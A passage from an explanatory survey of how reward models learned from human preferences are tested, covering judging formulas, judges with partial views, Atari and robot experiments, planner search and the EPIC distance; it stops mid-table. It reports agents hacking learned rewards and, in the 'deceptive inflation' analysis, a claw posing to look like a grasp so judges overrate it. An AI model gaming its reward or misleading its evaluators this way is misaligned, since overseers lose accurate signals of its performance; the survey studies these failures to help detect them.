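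They then measured how well each formula predicted the answers, using the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time gives 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond very roughly to giving the chosen answer a probability of 54% and 57%. Regret is therefore the better description, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. They also ran a more direct test, using pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

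The choice of formula affected the trained agent's driving less than it affected the predictions. When Knox and colleagues trained on at least a tenth of the data, about 180 preferences, both formulas led to near-optimal driving. With between 18 and 90 preferences, the regret formula did so more often. Summed reward had an advantage in this test, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward formula led to worse driving than moving at random.

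If judges go by regret but engineers train with the standard formula, the network will fit the labels best by learning each step's advantage, which is the step's regret with the sign reversed. In the grid, every step has a true reward of −1, but the network would give 0 to a step towards the goal and −2 to a step away from it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when this advantage is used as a reward. If the network learns the advantage exactly, the best policy stays the same, because the changes in V* cancel over a full episode and leave only the starting value. But an output of zero now means that the agent could not have done better on that step, and an investigator who took it to mean that nothing good had happened would look for a fault that isn't there.

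Even a judge who always prefers the outcome with the higher total reward can give the reward model too little information. In another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe for 0 or take a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whatever the size of the prize. The labels are therefore the same for a prize of 9, when the agent should play safe, and a prize of 11, when it should gamble. A judge who sometimes made mistakes would reveal more, because the frequency of the mistakes depends on the difference in reward between the outcomes.

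Judging by regret requires the judge to recognise good play, which non-experts are less likely to do. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge by either regret or summed reward, depending on how the researchers instruct them and what the interface shows. Researchers could therefore try to change how people judge instead of changing the formula, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes this approach. The paper also notes that summed reward remains appealing because it makes the reward function easier to learn.

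### Judges who want something other than the score

In the delivery study, the judges knew the true reward and had instructions to maximise it, whereas judges usually have only a task description and their own taste.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on robot learning, had five volunteers compare clips after a short practice round. The interface showed each clip's true total reward above the animation, to help when a pair was hard to judge. In comparisons like the paper's example, most of the volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't give a count, and five people is a very small sample. But the volunteers could see the true rewards, so neither an accidental error nor a poor view of the clips explains their choice.

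Whether such a label is an error depends on the purpose of the experiment. The volunteers were wrong if the hidden score defines success, but if the aim is a robot that people like to watch, the score is the wrong measure and an agent that maximised it would have failed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work by Christiano and colleagues, presents the freedom to depart from the score as an advantage. Its example is the Enduro agent that kept level with other cars, although the game awards points for passing them. An evaluator who looked only at the points would conclude that the reward model had failed.

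Different judges can also want different things. Suppose that 70% of them always prefer the faster of two clips and 30% always prefer the neater one. A network trained on their pooled answers fits a probability of 0.7 for the faster clip, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This is a mild preference for speed that none of the judges holds, and the network would learn the same from a single judge who picked the faster clip 70% of the time. Recording who gave each label makes it possible to distinguish the two cases. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* uses such labels to sort users into groups.

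### Judges who cannot see what happened

The human judges misjudged the simulated claw positioned between the camera and an object because video from one angle contains little information about depth. A second judge watching the same video would probably have made the same mistake.

To fix this, OpenAI drew thick white lines into the scene, which let the judges estimate depth. It reports that the lines solved this particular problem but gives no before-and-after figures.

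Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out the general case. They assume that a judge sees an observation O(s) of what really happened, s, and forms a belief B about which events could lie behind it. The judge then compares clips by their expected return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Ordinary preference training assumes that the judge sees everything, so even with unlimited data it learns G_obs, the return as it appears to the judge, instead of the true return G.

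Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real grasp by the claw is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, and that a claw posed in front of the object looks exactly like a grasp. When the judge sees either one, they think a grasp is 80% likely and rate it 0.8. A policy that tries to grasp the object succeeds 60% of the time and visibly fails otherwise, so its average rating is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A policy that only poses is rated 0.8 every time. Training therefore favours posing, even though its true value is 0.

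A more suspicious judge doesn't help, because the suspicion lowers the ratings of honest grasps too. If the judge's belief that a grasp is real is only 10%, posing is still rated higher, at 0.1 compared with 0.06 for honest grasping.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the judge overestimate its performance more than a truly optimal policy would, and gets a better rating. They also define an opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent gives up true reward to stop the judge from underestimating it. Their example is a software assistant whose user reads only a log. A successful installation normally leaves no message. If the user takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job, the user will train it to print long reports that the user would rather not read. Their proof covers cases where each situation always produces the same observation.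 If training on the judge's view then yields a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly optimal policy that the training would reject. The proof assumes that the judge's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, an assumption they regard as optimistic.

If the engineers know what the judge believes, they can put B into the training formula and try to recover G. Lang and colleagues tested this on four variants of the software task, using a program as the judge and specifying its beliefs exactly. Standard training produced a worse policy than necessary in all four. The corrected version found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those three to luck.

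The remaining failure has the same structure as the claw case. When two outcomes look identical, the judge's answers depend only on the average of their values, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each outcome is. If the judge is 80% sure of seeing a grasp rather than a pose, and a grasp is worth 1 and a pose 0, the average is 0.8. The average is also 0.8 if a grasp is worth 0.75 and a pose 1, so a reward model with those values would fit every label while rating the pose above the grasp. Only information that distinguishes the two outcomes can show which values are right.

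A second camera could help the judge see depth, as OpenAI's white lines did. In a programmed simulator, the experimenter could also show the judge the exact distance between claw and object. A synthetic oracle already has access to such measurements, so a method can pass every test with an oracle and still fail with people who watch a screen. Judging is harder when a learned simulator produces the videos, because blur can hide the object the judge is supposed to look for.

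Lang and colleagues suggest two ideas but tested neither. One is to combine a few judgements based on full information with many based on partial views, which are easier to collect. The other is to let the judge ask the agent about single facts that matter for the reward, such as whether the claw is touching the object. Questioning the agent would remove the need to model the judge's beliefs, but the engineers would need a reliable way to read the agent's beliefs out of its network and translate them into human terms.

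## Testing a reward model in a simulator with a known score

When a simulator keeps a hidden score, an experimenter can measure the harm done by these judging errors and any other errors in the reward model. In the usual test, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method, the experimenter trains a policy on the reward model and then averages the policy's true return over several episodes.

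*SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from a video-language model's judgements, typically used 20 simulated test episodes at a time and repeated the training with three random seeds. An episode counted as a success if the robot met the true success condition at any moment, so a reward model that taught the robot to lift objects and then drop them could have got a perfect success rate.

A true return is hard to interpret without a comparison, so experimenters may also train the same agent on the true reward. *RoboReward* (2026) makes this comparison for robot reward models. Policies trained on a learned progress score had nearly the same true success rate as policies trained on the true reward, but policies trained on a learned yes-or-no judgement of success did significantly worse.

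### Good reward models that fail and bad ones that pass

A good reward model can fail the test because the policy learner is weak. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared its agent with the one from the 2017 experiments. Both learned from preferences with nearly the same reward network, but they used different reinforcement learning algorithms. In Enduro, the 2017 agent scored 0 with 3,300 labels and the newer one scored 1,400 with 3,400. Anyone who had tried only the older algorithm would have concluded that an agent can't learn Enduro from preferences. In BeamRider, the older agent did better, scoring 10,000 to the newer one's 4,000.

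The two agents had different reward models because each model learned from clips of its own agent. A driver that never overtakes produces no clips of overtaking for anyone to prefer, so a weak policy learner can also make the reward model worse.

The opposite error, in which a flawed reward model passes the test, occurs when the model's mistakes don't matter in the test environment, as in the earlier example with three places. Gleave and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the environment moves the agent to a random situation whatever action it takes. All policies then earn the same average return, so every reward model passes.

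### The nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues wanted to know how badly an agent scored and why. They used six games from the 2017 study and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which random exploration yields hardly any reward.

The agent first learned to imitate an expert game tester, who had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. It then trained on rewards from a model that learned from comparisons of 25-step clips (1.7 seconds each). The largest experiments used 6,800 labeled comparisons, 500 of them collected before the main training and the rest at a decreasing rate over 50 million steps. The smallest used 1,133. A synthetic oracle labeled most of the comparisons, and contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labeled the others. In some runs, a program added comparisons in which a clip from a demonstration was always preferred to a clip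 of the early agent.

With both demonstrations and preferences, the agent did better than pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where preference feedback badly hurt its performance unless the researchers added the automatic comparisons. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge.

The next table compares the average scores of agents trained on synthetic labels, including the automatic comparisons, with those of a similar agent trained on the true reward.

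| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues warn that this comparison is uneven, because the agent in the right-hand column received a reward at every step, while the labels covered less than 1% of the other agent's experience. It still shows that this kind of agent can play Seaquest. The player controls a submarine that has to surface for air, which the agents trained on preferences never learned to do. As in 2017, the researchers had hidden the ends of episodes from the agent. They replaced each ending with a small penalty, but an agent that stayed submerged gained more than that from the extra time it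 could spend shooting enemies. Part of the low score therefore came from the design of the experiment. The researchers also blame the preference comparisons, which didn't convey how much more rescuing divers is worth than hitting a few enemies.

### Four causes and the comparisons that separate them

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a bad score. The reward model may have failed to fit its labels, or the agent may have failed to maximise the learned reward. If people gave the labels, they may also have made mistakes or wanted something other than the game's score.

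To check the fit, the researchers compared the reward model's loss with the lowest loss that any model could reach. Each tie has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, whatever the network predicts, so in a game where three quarters of the pairs are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.52. In four games the loss stayed fairly close to this limit. The agent played Enduro well even though the loss there was more than four times the limit. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so the oracle picked a winner even between clips that differed by a single point. The reward model never learned these tiny differences, but it did learn that crashes lower the score.

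A more direct check compares the learned reward with the true one. For each game, the researchers cut rollouts of a finished agent into stretches and plotted the total learned reward of each stretch against its total true reward. The zero point and scale of a learned reward are arbitrary, so the points for a perfect reward model would all fall on a straight line. They made one plot for stretches of 25 steps, the length of a clip, and another for stretches of 1,000 steps, a little over a minute of play.

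With synthetic labels, plots of learned reward against true reward came reasonably close to a line in most games, especially over 1,000 steps. Longer stretches make a reward model look better partly because they hide timing errors. A predicted reward that comes a second too early may fall into the wrong 25-step stretch but usually falls into the right 1,000-step one. Independent errors also partly cancel over longer stretches. A 1,000-step stretch contains 40 clips, so its total reward is about 40 times that of one clip, while its random error is only about six times as large.

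From the plots, the researchers ruled out a badly fitted reward model in most games. If an agent with synthetic labels still scored badly in those games, the only remaining explanation was that it had failed to maximise the learned reward. The researchers never tested this explanation separately. They reached it by elimination, so it depends on the plots, which cover only the situations that one fully trained agent visited.

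Human labels introduce the other two causes together. Agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on synthetic ones in most games, but better in BeamRider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. To test whether labeling mistakes were responsible, the researchers had the oracle give wrong answers at several fixed rates. Error rates of 5% to 10%, the same as the human judges', did little harm in most games but significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

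In Breakout and Pong, the more likely explanation is that the judges wanted something else. This evidence is limited because each plot has only one run with human labels, and because the oracle's errors were random, while a tired or confused person's errors may not be.

### Enduro, Q*bert and Montezuma's Revenge

The plots for these three games differ in ways that an average score would not show. In Enduro, the reward models trained on human labels and on synthetic labels both followed the true reward well, particularly over long stretches.

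In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its tiles. The reward model trained on human labels couldn't distinguish a 25-step clip in which the agent covered one tile from a clip in which it covered two, although the one trained on synthetic labels could. Over 1,000 steps, both were well aligned with the score. Results in Hero were similar. The human-trained model would have done worse in a test on single clips, but its coarseness made little difference to the agent's play over a longer period.

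Synthetic labels worked in Montezuma's Revenge, but human labels failed. The game has few rewards, so most pairs of clips are ties, and each wrong label matters more. The human judge also marked the agent down for dying, which the game's score does not do. The resulting agent was passive, presumably because doing very little is the safest way to avoid dying.

The judges' attempts to help caused similar trouble elsewhere. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could then gain reward by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit. The human annotator also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This is understandable in a game that is hard to explore, but it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. For example,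 an agent can repeatedly collect a reward for heading towards a door without going through it. Demonstrations gave more consistent guidance because they showed the whole route.

### Freezing the reward model

All of these plots show how a reward model performed on rollouts from an agent trained alongside it. To test the reward model with a different agent, Ibarz and colleagues took the model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

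A new agent trained on the finished reward model did not do significantly better than the original agent in any game, even though it had the finished reward from its first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The researchers plotted predicted and true return during this training for three games, and in these the predicted return rose sharply while the true return, the game score, collapsed.

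These two curves give more evidence about the cause than the score alone. The new agent clearly maximised the learned reward, so a weak policy learner can't explain the result. Human error can't explain it either if the frozen models came from the synthetic experiments, as the choice of a best run suggests. The reward model was wrong about behaviour that its training data didn't cover. This doesn't fit neatly into the list of four causes, because the network may have fitted every label it had. The endless Pong volleys of 2017 came from the same kind of gap in the training data.

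Ibarz and colleagues link the loopholes to the looser fit over short stretches. Suppose a reward model has learned to give a reward just before the player picks up a key. The early reward makes no difference for an agent that goes on to take the key. But a new agent might learn to collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the key, stepping back and approaching again. The plot over 1,000 steps would show a good fit for the first agent and a very poor one for the second.

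During normal training, new labels close such loopholes because the annotator soon sees clips of the agent's latest trick. If the trick takes up a tenth of the agent's time, about a fifth of randomly drawn pairs of clips will include it.

Correcting the reward model with new feedback takes time. The synthetic oracle answered after every 100,000 steps, but people labelled clips only about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps. Even with continuing feedback, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. They found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. In language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds of feedback reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

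McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that most earlier work had tested only policies trained alongside the reward model. They call it a relearning failure when a new policy can't learn the task from the finished reward model. In small tabular environments and continuous control tasks, the severity of these failures could depend on the reward model's design and the trajectories in its training data. They recommend training new agents on the finished reward model more regularly as part of evaluation.

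Failing a frozen-model test proves that the reward model has a loophole at least one learner can find. Passing is much weaker evidence that no loophole exists, because another learner, a different starting position or longer training might still uncover one. The test also needs the true score, because in Hero the predicted return alone would have looked like excellent progress.

### The same reward model under harder search

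In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) show how much a reward model's pass depends on the learner. They had a planner search against fixed reward models in the real simulator, so no learned dynamics model could cause errors. As a control, they ran the same planner with the true reward.

At each step, the planner starts from a plan proposed by a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. It makes 256 noisy variants of the plan, each 20 actions long, and adds up the reward model's scores for each one. Then it averages the plans, giving plan i the weight

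$$w_i \propto \exp(\hat J_i / \lambda)$$

where Ĵ is the predicted return, and carries out the first action of the average. The temperature λ controls how hard the planner searches. If one plan's predicted return is 1 higher than another's, it gets 1.4 times the weight at λ = 3. At λ = 0.01 it gets practically all of it.

The table gives the true returns. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running and hopping robots, and in the other tasks a robot arm opens a drawer or slides a plate.

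| Task and labels | Imitating policy alone | Gentle search (λ = 3) | Hard search (λ = 0.01) | Hard search with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

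Using the reward model trained on 300 human labels, the planner opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search and in none of the 20 with hard search. The gentle planner did no better than one that ignored the reward model and averaged all the plans equally, so the reward model would pass a test with gentle search mainly because the planner hardly used it.

In Hopper, harder search with the true reward, the control, reduced the return from 575 to 396, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead, too few to predict that the robot will fall. Harder search with the learned reward gave a return of 356, and the difference between 356 and 396 is within the experiment's uncertainty. Without the control, someone would probably have blamed the reward model for a failure caused mostly by the planner.

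Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how misleading the predicted improvement can be:

$$|\text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain}| \le \sigma_e\, s$$

The gain is the improvement over averaging all the plans equally. σₑ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the plans, and s measures how unevenly the planner weights the plans. If the planner divides its weight equally among the best half of the 256 plans, s is 1. If it picks only the best plan, s is about 16, so the same reward model can be wrong about the gain by about 16 times as much. An error that is the same for every plan has no effect, because it doesn't change their order.

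Predicted and true return don't always diverge as they did in the Atari games. For the drawer with synthetic labels, the predicted return of the robot's executed behaviour rose as the true return fell. For the plate, and for the drawer with human labels, both fell. Bakshi and Bose interpret the second pattern as the planner repeatedly choosing plans that look good at the time but don't deliver the predicted reward once it replans, though they don't claim to have proved this. A fall in both returns would normally suggest that the planner can't maximise its reward, but the same planner did very well with the true reward.

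The human labels for the drawer agreed with the true ranking in 97.6% of the pairs that the judge decided, and the reward model predicted held-out answers with 97% accuracy. The problem was the 55 pairs that the judge couldn't tell apart. When the researchers ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they dropped 55 random pairs. When they used only the pairs that the judge had decided, hard search never opened the drawer, even with those pairs ranked correctly. The planner has to choose between nearly identical plans, and the close comparisons contained the information it needed. In the B-Pref experiments, by contrast, teachers that skipped questions or declared ties did no clear harm.

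As in the Atari games, labels on the agent's own behaviour helped most. When the researchers used half of their 500 synthetic labels on clips of the planner's behaviour, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834.

### When the reward itself is written by hand

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also reports observed and true return side by side, although its experiment doesn't involve a reward model learned from preferences. An agent moves around a grid where the observed reward is 4 for a trap square and 10 for the goal, while a hidden true reward penalises the traps. An ordinary learning agent had an observed return of 57.8 and a true return of −19.8.

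Singha's method gives less weight to actions whose value is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several value estimates and among three programs that simulate human annotators. The observed return fell to 9.1 and the true return rose to −4.0. The paper gives the remaining gap as 3.2, but it defines the gap as the absolute difference, which is 13.1. An agent that wandered for all 40 steps of an episode would also get a true return of −4.0, if the true reward includes the stated penalty of 0.1 per step.

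The result also depends on how Singha designed the annotators. One gives the traps erratic rewards and another gives them a moderate, steady reward, so their disagreement marks the squares the agent should avoid. Human judges who were all fooled in the same way would not disagree, so their ratings would give no such warning.

### A rising score that hides a fault

A true score that counts only successes can improve throughout training even when the reward model is bad. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from the *Robometer* (2026) model, which estimates a robot's progress from camera images and a written instruction. They classified what happened from the simulator's record of each drawer's position, and trained control policies on the simulator's own signal for a completed task.

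Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but it also raised the share of episodes in which the robot failed the task and opened the wrong drawer, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the true signal raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Because the success rate rose in both cases, it would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer failures under Robometer.

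The usual check on the reward model would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer scores a randomly drawn success above a randomly drawn failure 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures, this falls to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is high because in most failures the robot accomplishes little, which makes them easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the initial policy π₀. The best policy under that trade-off is

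$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where τ is a whole episode, r is its reward, and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, a type of episode becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all episodes. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all episodes together 0.32. Both types were therefore bound to increase, although the reward model ranked successes slightly higher. Treating every episode as if it had the average reward of its type, and setting β to 0.5, the formula predicts about 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures. After training, the measured figures were about 27% and 25%.

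The researchers confirmed the cause by changing the reward. After each episode, they used the simulator to return every object the instruction didn't mention to its starting position, re-rendered the images, and had Robometer score the new images. Successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9. When they re-rendered the images without moving anything back, wrong-drawer failures still increased, so the reward for moving the wrong object was responsible.

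In a second task, the arm had to stack a particular cube. Before training, the researchers also predicted, from the initial policy's episodes and their scores, that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. After training, wrong stacks had risen from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and had disappeared in the other two.

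## Measuring a reward model without training an agent

Training a policy on a reward model can take hours, and the result depends on the policy learner as well as the reward model. Several faster tests evaluate the reward model directly. Only some need the true reward, but the results of all of them depend heavily on which situations the experimenter samples.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

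The simplest test uses comparisons the reward model has not trained on. Held-out accuracy is the share of these in which the model gives the higher total reward to the clip the judge preferred. It takes seconds to compute and doesn't require knowing the true reward. It can reveal that a network has memorised its labels or is too small to fit them.

A reward model's test score is an average over pairs of clips like the ones the judges labelled. An agent that trains on the reward model changes its behaviour to collect more predicted reward, and it may end up in situations that few or none of those clips showed. The score also depends on how hard the pairs are. Almost any reward model will score high on a test set full of pairs that show a competent robot and a flailing one.

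Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how far a reward model's accuracy and usefulness can diverge. In the Reacher task, a simulated arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the person's arm. To get behaviour of varying quality, the researchers replaced an expert policy's actions with random ones at six rates from 0% to 100%. A program then compared every pair among 324 trajectories by their true reward. This produced 52,326 correct labels, many times more than the human judges gave in the 2017 experiments.

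The researchers trained one policy on the resulting reward model and another on the true reward, then scored both policies with both rewards. Each pair of figures below lists the policy trained on the reward model first.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Predicted return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
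| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model assigned a higher predicted return to the bad policy than to the good one. The fault was therefore in the reward model, and a better policy learner would not have helped. If the learner had been too weak, the good policy would have had the higher predicted return, and the learner would have failed to find it.

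The same check gave the opposite result for HalfCheetah, the running robot. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the reward model had a true return of 1,237, while the one trained on the true reward had 3,447. But the reward model also scored the policy trained on the true reward higher, at 816 compared with 191. It had ranked the two correctly, and the policy learner had failed to find the better behaviour. An engineer without a true reward could run a similar check using a demonstration that people agree is good. If the reward model scores the demonstration below the agent's bad behaviour, the reward model is wrong about at least that pair.

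### How the reward models went wrong

In Feeding, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded trajectories. The signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, therefore rose and fell with the distance between them. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference instead of a smaller distance, so it scored a spoon behind the person's head higher than a spoon at the mouth.

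In Reacher, the training data had a slight excess of states in which the arm moved fast and the reward was high. The trained agent folded its arm and spun. The reward model could correctly rank a folded arm below a successful reach when both came from the test set, but none of those folded arms spun as fast as the agent's.

Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the data but doesn't make it good. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares it to a known problem in the game CoinRun, where the coin always lies to the right and an agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. The reward in CoinRun is correct and only the policy is wrong, whereas in Feeding the reward model itself rewards the wrong thing, which will affect every policy trained on it.

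More data didn't reliably help. As the Reacher dataset grew from 780 comparisons to 7,140 and then 52,326, held-out accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.2% and then 96.6%. The true return rose from −13.3 to −11.9, then fell to −42.7, although the success rate increased from 4% to 10%.

Removing inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speed, greatly improved the Reacher agent. It did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was one that the true reward uses. In Itch Scratching, the reward model had all the information needed to recognise a scratch but never learned to combine it. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers supplied a signal that directly indicated a scratch.

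They also tried B-Pref's imperfect teachers. Reward models trained on labels from the random and skipping teachers had test accuracies at least as high as those trained on the oracle's labels, but led to much worse policies. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Rahtz and colleagues also found that test loss matched performance poorly when their agent collected apples.

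An engineer can look for this kind of error without knowing the true reward. A saliency map shows how the predicted reward would change if each input rose slightly. For Feeding, the effect of moving the spoon should change sign once the spoon passes the mouth, but the map showed that it stayed nearly constant. The method depends on knowing which inputs should matter and on having named inputs, because a map over image pixels is harder to read.

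### From average error to lost return

A short calculation shows when a small error on the training data does limit the damage. Let ε be the reward model's average error per step over the data, ignoring signs and assuming that it uses the same scale and zero point as the true reward. Suppose also that no policy spends more than K times as large a share of its (discounted) time in any situation as the data does. Then the policy π̂ that is best under the reward model loses at most

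$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2K\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the truly best policy π*. The reasoning has two steps. The reward model scores π̂ at least as high as π*, so any true loss must come from overrating π̂, underrating π*, or both. And since neither policy meets an error more than K times as often as the data does, each of these two mistakes is at most Kε/(1−γ).

Suppose that one recorded step in 10,000 shows a spinning arm, and that the reward model overrates spinning by 100 and is otherwise perfect. The average error ε on the recorded steps is then 0.01, which looks excellent, but an agent that spins all the time gets a reward that is 100 too high at every step. Spinning is 10,000 times as common in this agent's steps as in the recorded ones, so K is 10,000 and Kε is 100.

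If a fixed dataset covers every situation, a small enough error therefore guarantees a small loss. But no level of error is safe for all datasets, because the mistake can occur in a rarer situation. If the data leaves out a situation altogether, K is infinite and there is no guarantee. Held-out accuracy is even weaker evidence than a measurement of ε, because it depends only on which of two totals is larger.

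### Positive correlation with the true reward

When the true reward is available, checking that the learned reward rises and falls with it is not enough to test a reward model, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) show in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine stand-in rewards by hand for simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game, and trained policies of different sizes on them. In five of the nine, the true reward dropped as the policies became more capable.

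In one of the traffic simulations, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward is based on commuting time, and the stand-in reward is based on average speed. Small policy networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their car on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because some passengers never reached their destinations.

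For four of the cases, Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between the two rewards over 30 rollouts, once with a policy from the first 1% of training and once with a trained one. The correlation was positive in all but one case. It was lower for the trained policy but still high, yet agents hacked the stand-in reward.

The correlation still carries some information about reward hacking. The one negative correlation, in a merging-traffic case, went with the worst hacking, and pairs with very high correlations showed none. But the correlation describes a policy's typical rollouts, while training searches for unusual ones. The rewards were also hand-written, and their errors are simpler than those of a network.

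### Changes that leave the best policy the same

Comparing two rewards number by number doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. If one reward is exactly ten times the other, the numbers differ widely but every policy keeps its rank. If both rewards are tiny and one is the negative of the other, the numbers nearly agree but the rankings are opposite. A useful distance has to ignore differences that don't change how policies rank.

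Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they lead to the same best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. Multiplying a reward by a positive number has no effect on the best policy. The other harmless change is potential shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Φ can be any bounded function that assigns a number, the potential, to each situation. Over a trajectory, each potential enters once when the agent arrives and leaves again when it moves on, so the additions cancel in sequence and leave only

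$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term shrinks to zero as the trajectory gets longer. The second depends only on where the agent started, so its actions can't change that term.

If a potential rises by 1 with each step towards a key, and there is no discounting, potential shaping gives the agent 1 for each step closer and takes away 1 for each step back. The agent therefore gains nothing by going back and forth. The reward model in Ibarz and colleagues' example rewards each approach but does not penalise the retreat, so its reward is not potential shaping.

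The advantage that a network learns from judges who go by regret is the true reward with shaping added, and V* is the potential.

Adding a constant to every step's reward also counts as shaping in this theory, but only because the theory assumes the task never ends. A theorem from 1999 shows that any addition to the reward other than shaping will change the best policies for some reward in some environment.

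### The EPIC distance

The distance that Gleave and colleagues built on this is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form in which shaping has no effect, and then measures how well the two standard forms correlate. The standard form is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters S, A and S′ are situations and actions drawn independently at random, and 𝔼 is the average over those draws. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant that centres the result.

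Shaping disappears because its effects on the reward cancel out in the formula. If the potential of s rises by 1, the reward for the move from s to s′ falls by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts. If the potential of s′ rises by 1, the reward for the move rises by γ, but the average reward for leaving s′ falls by 1, and the formula multiplies that fall by γ, which cancels the rise.

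The second step uses the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms, over a chosen set of transitions called the coverage distribution:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly anticorrelated ones. Multiplying either reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

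Suppose that, in the earlier example of an agent that can reach A, B or C, the true rewards for entering the three places are 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model has learned 2, 0 and 1. When the reward depends only on the place the agent enters, the standard form is that place's reward minus the average over all places. If the coverage is uniform, this average is 1 for both the true and the learned rewards.

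| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, standard form | 1 | 0 | −1 |
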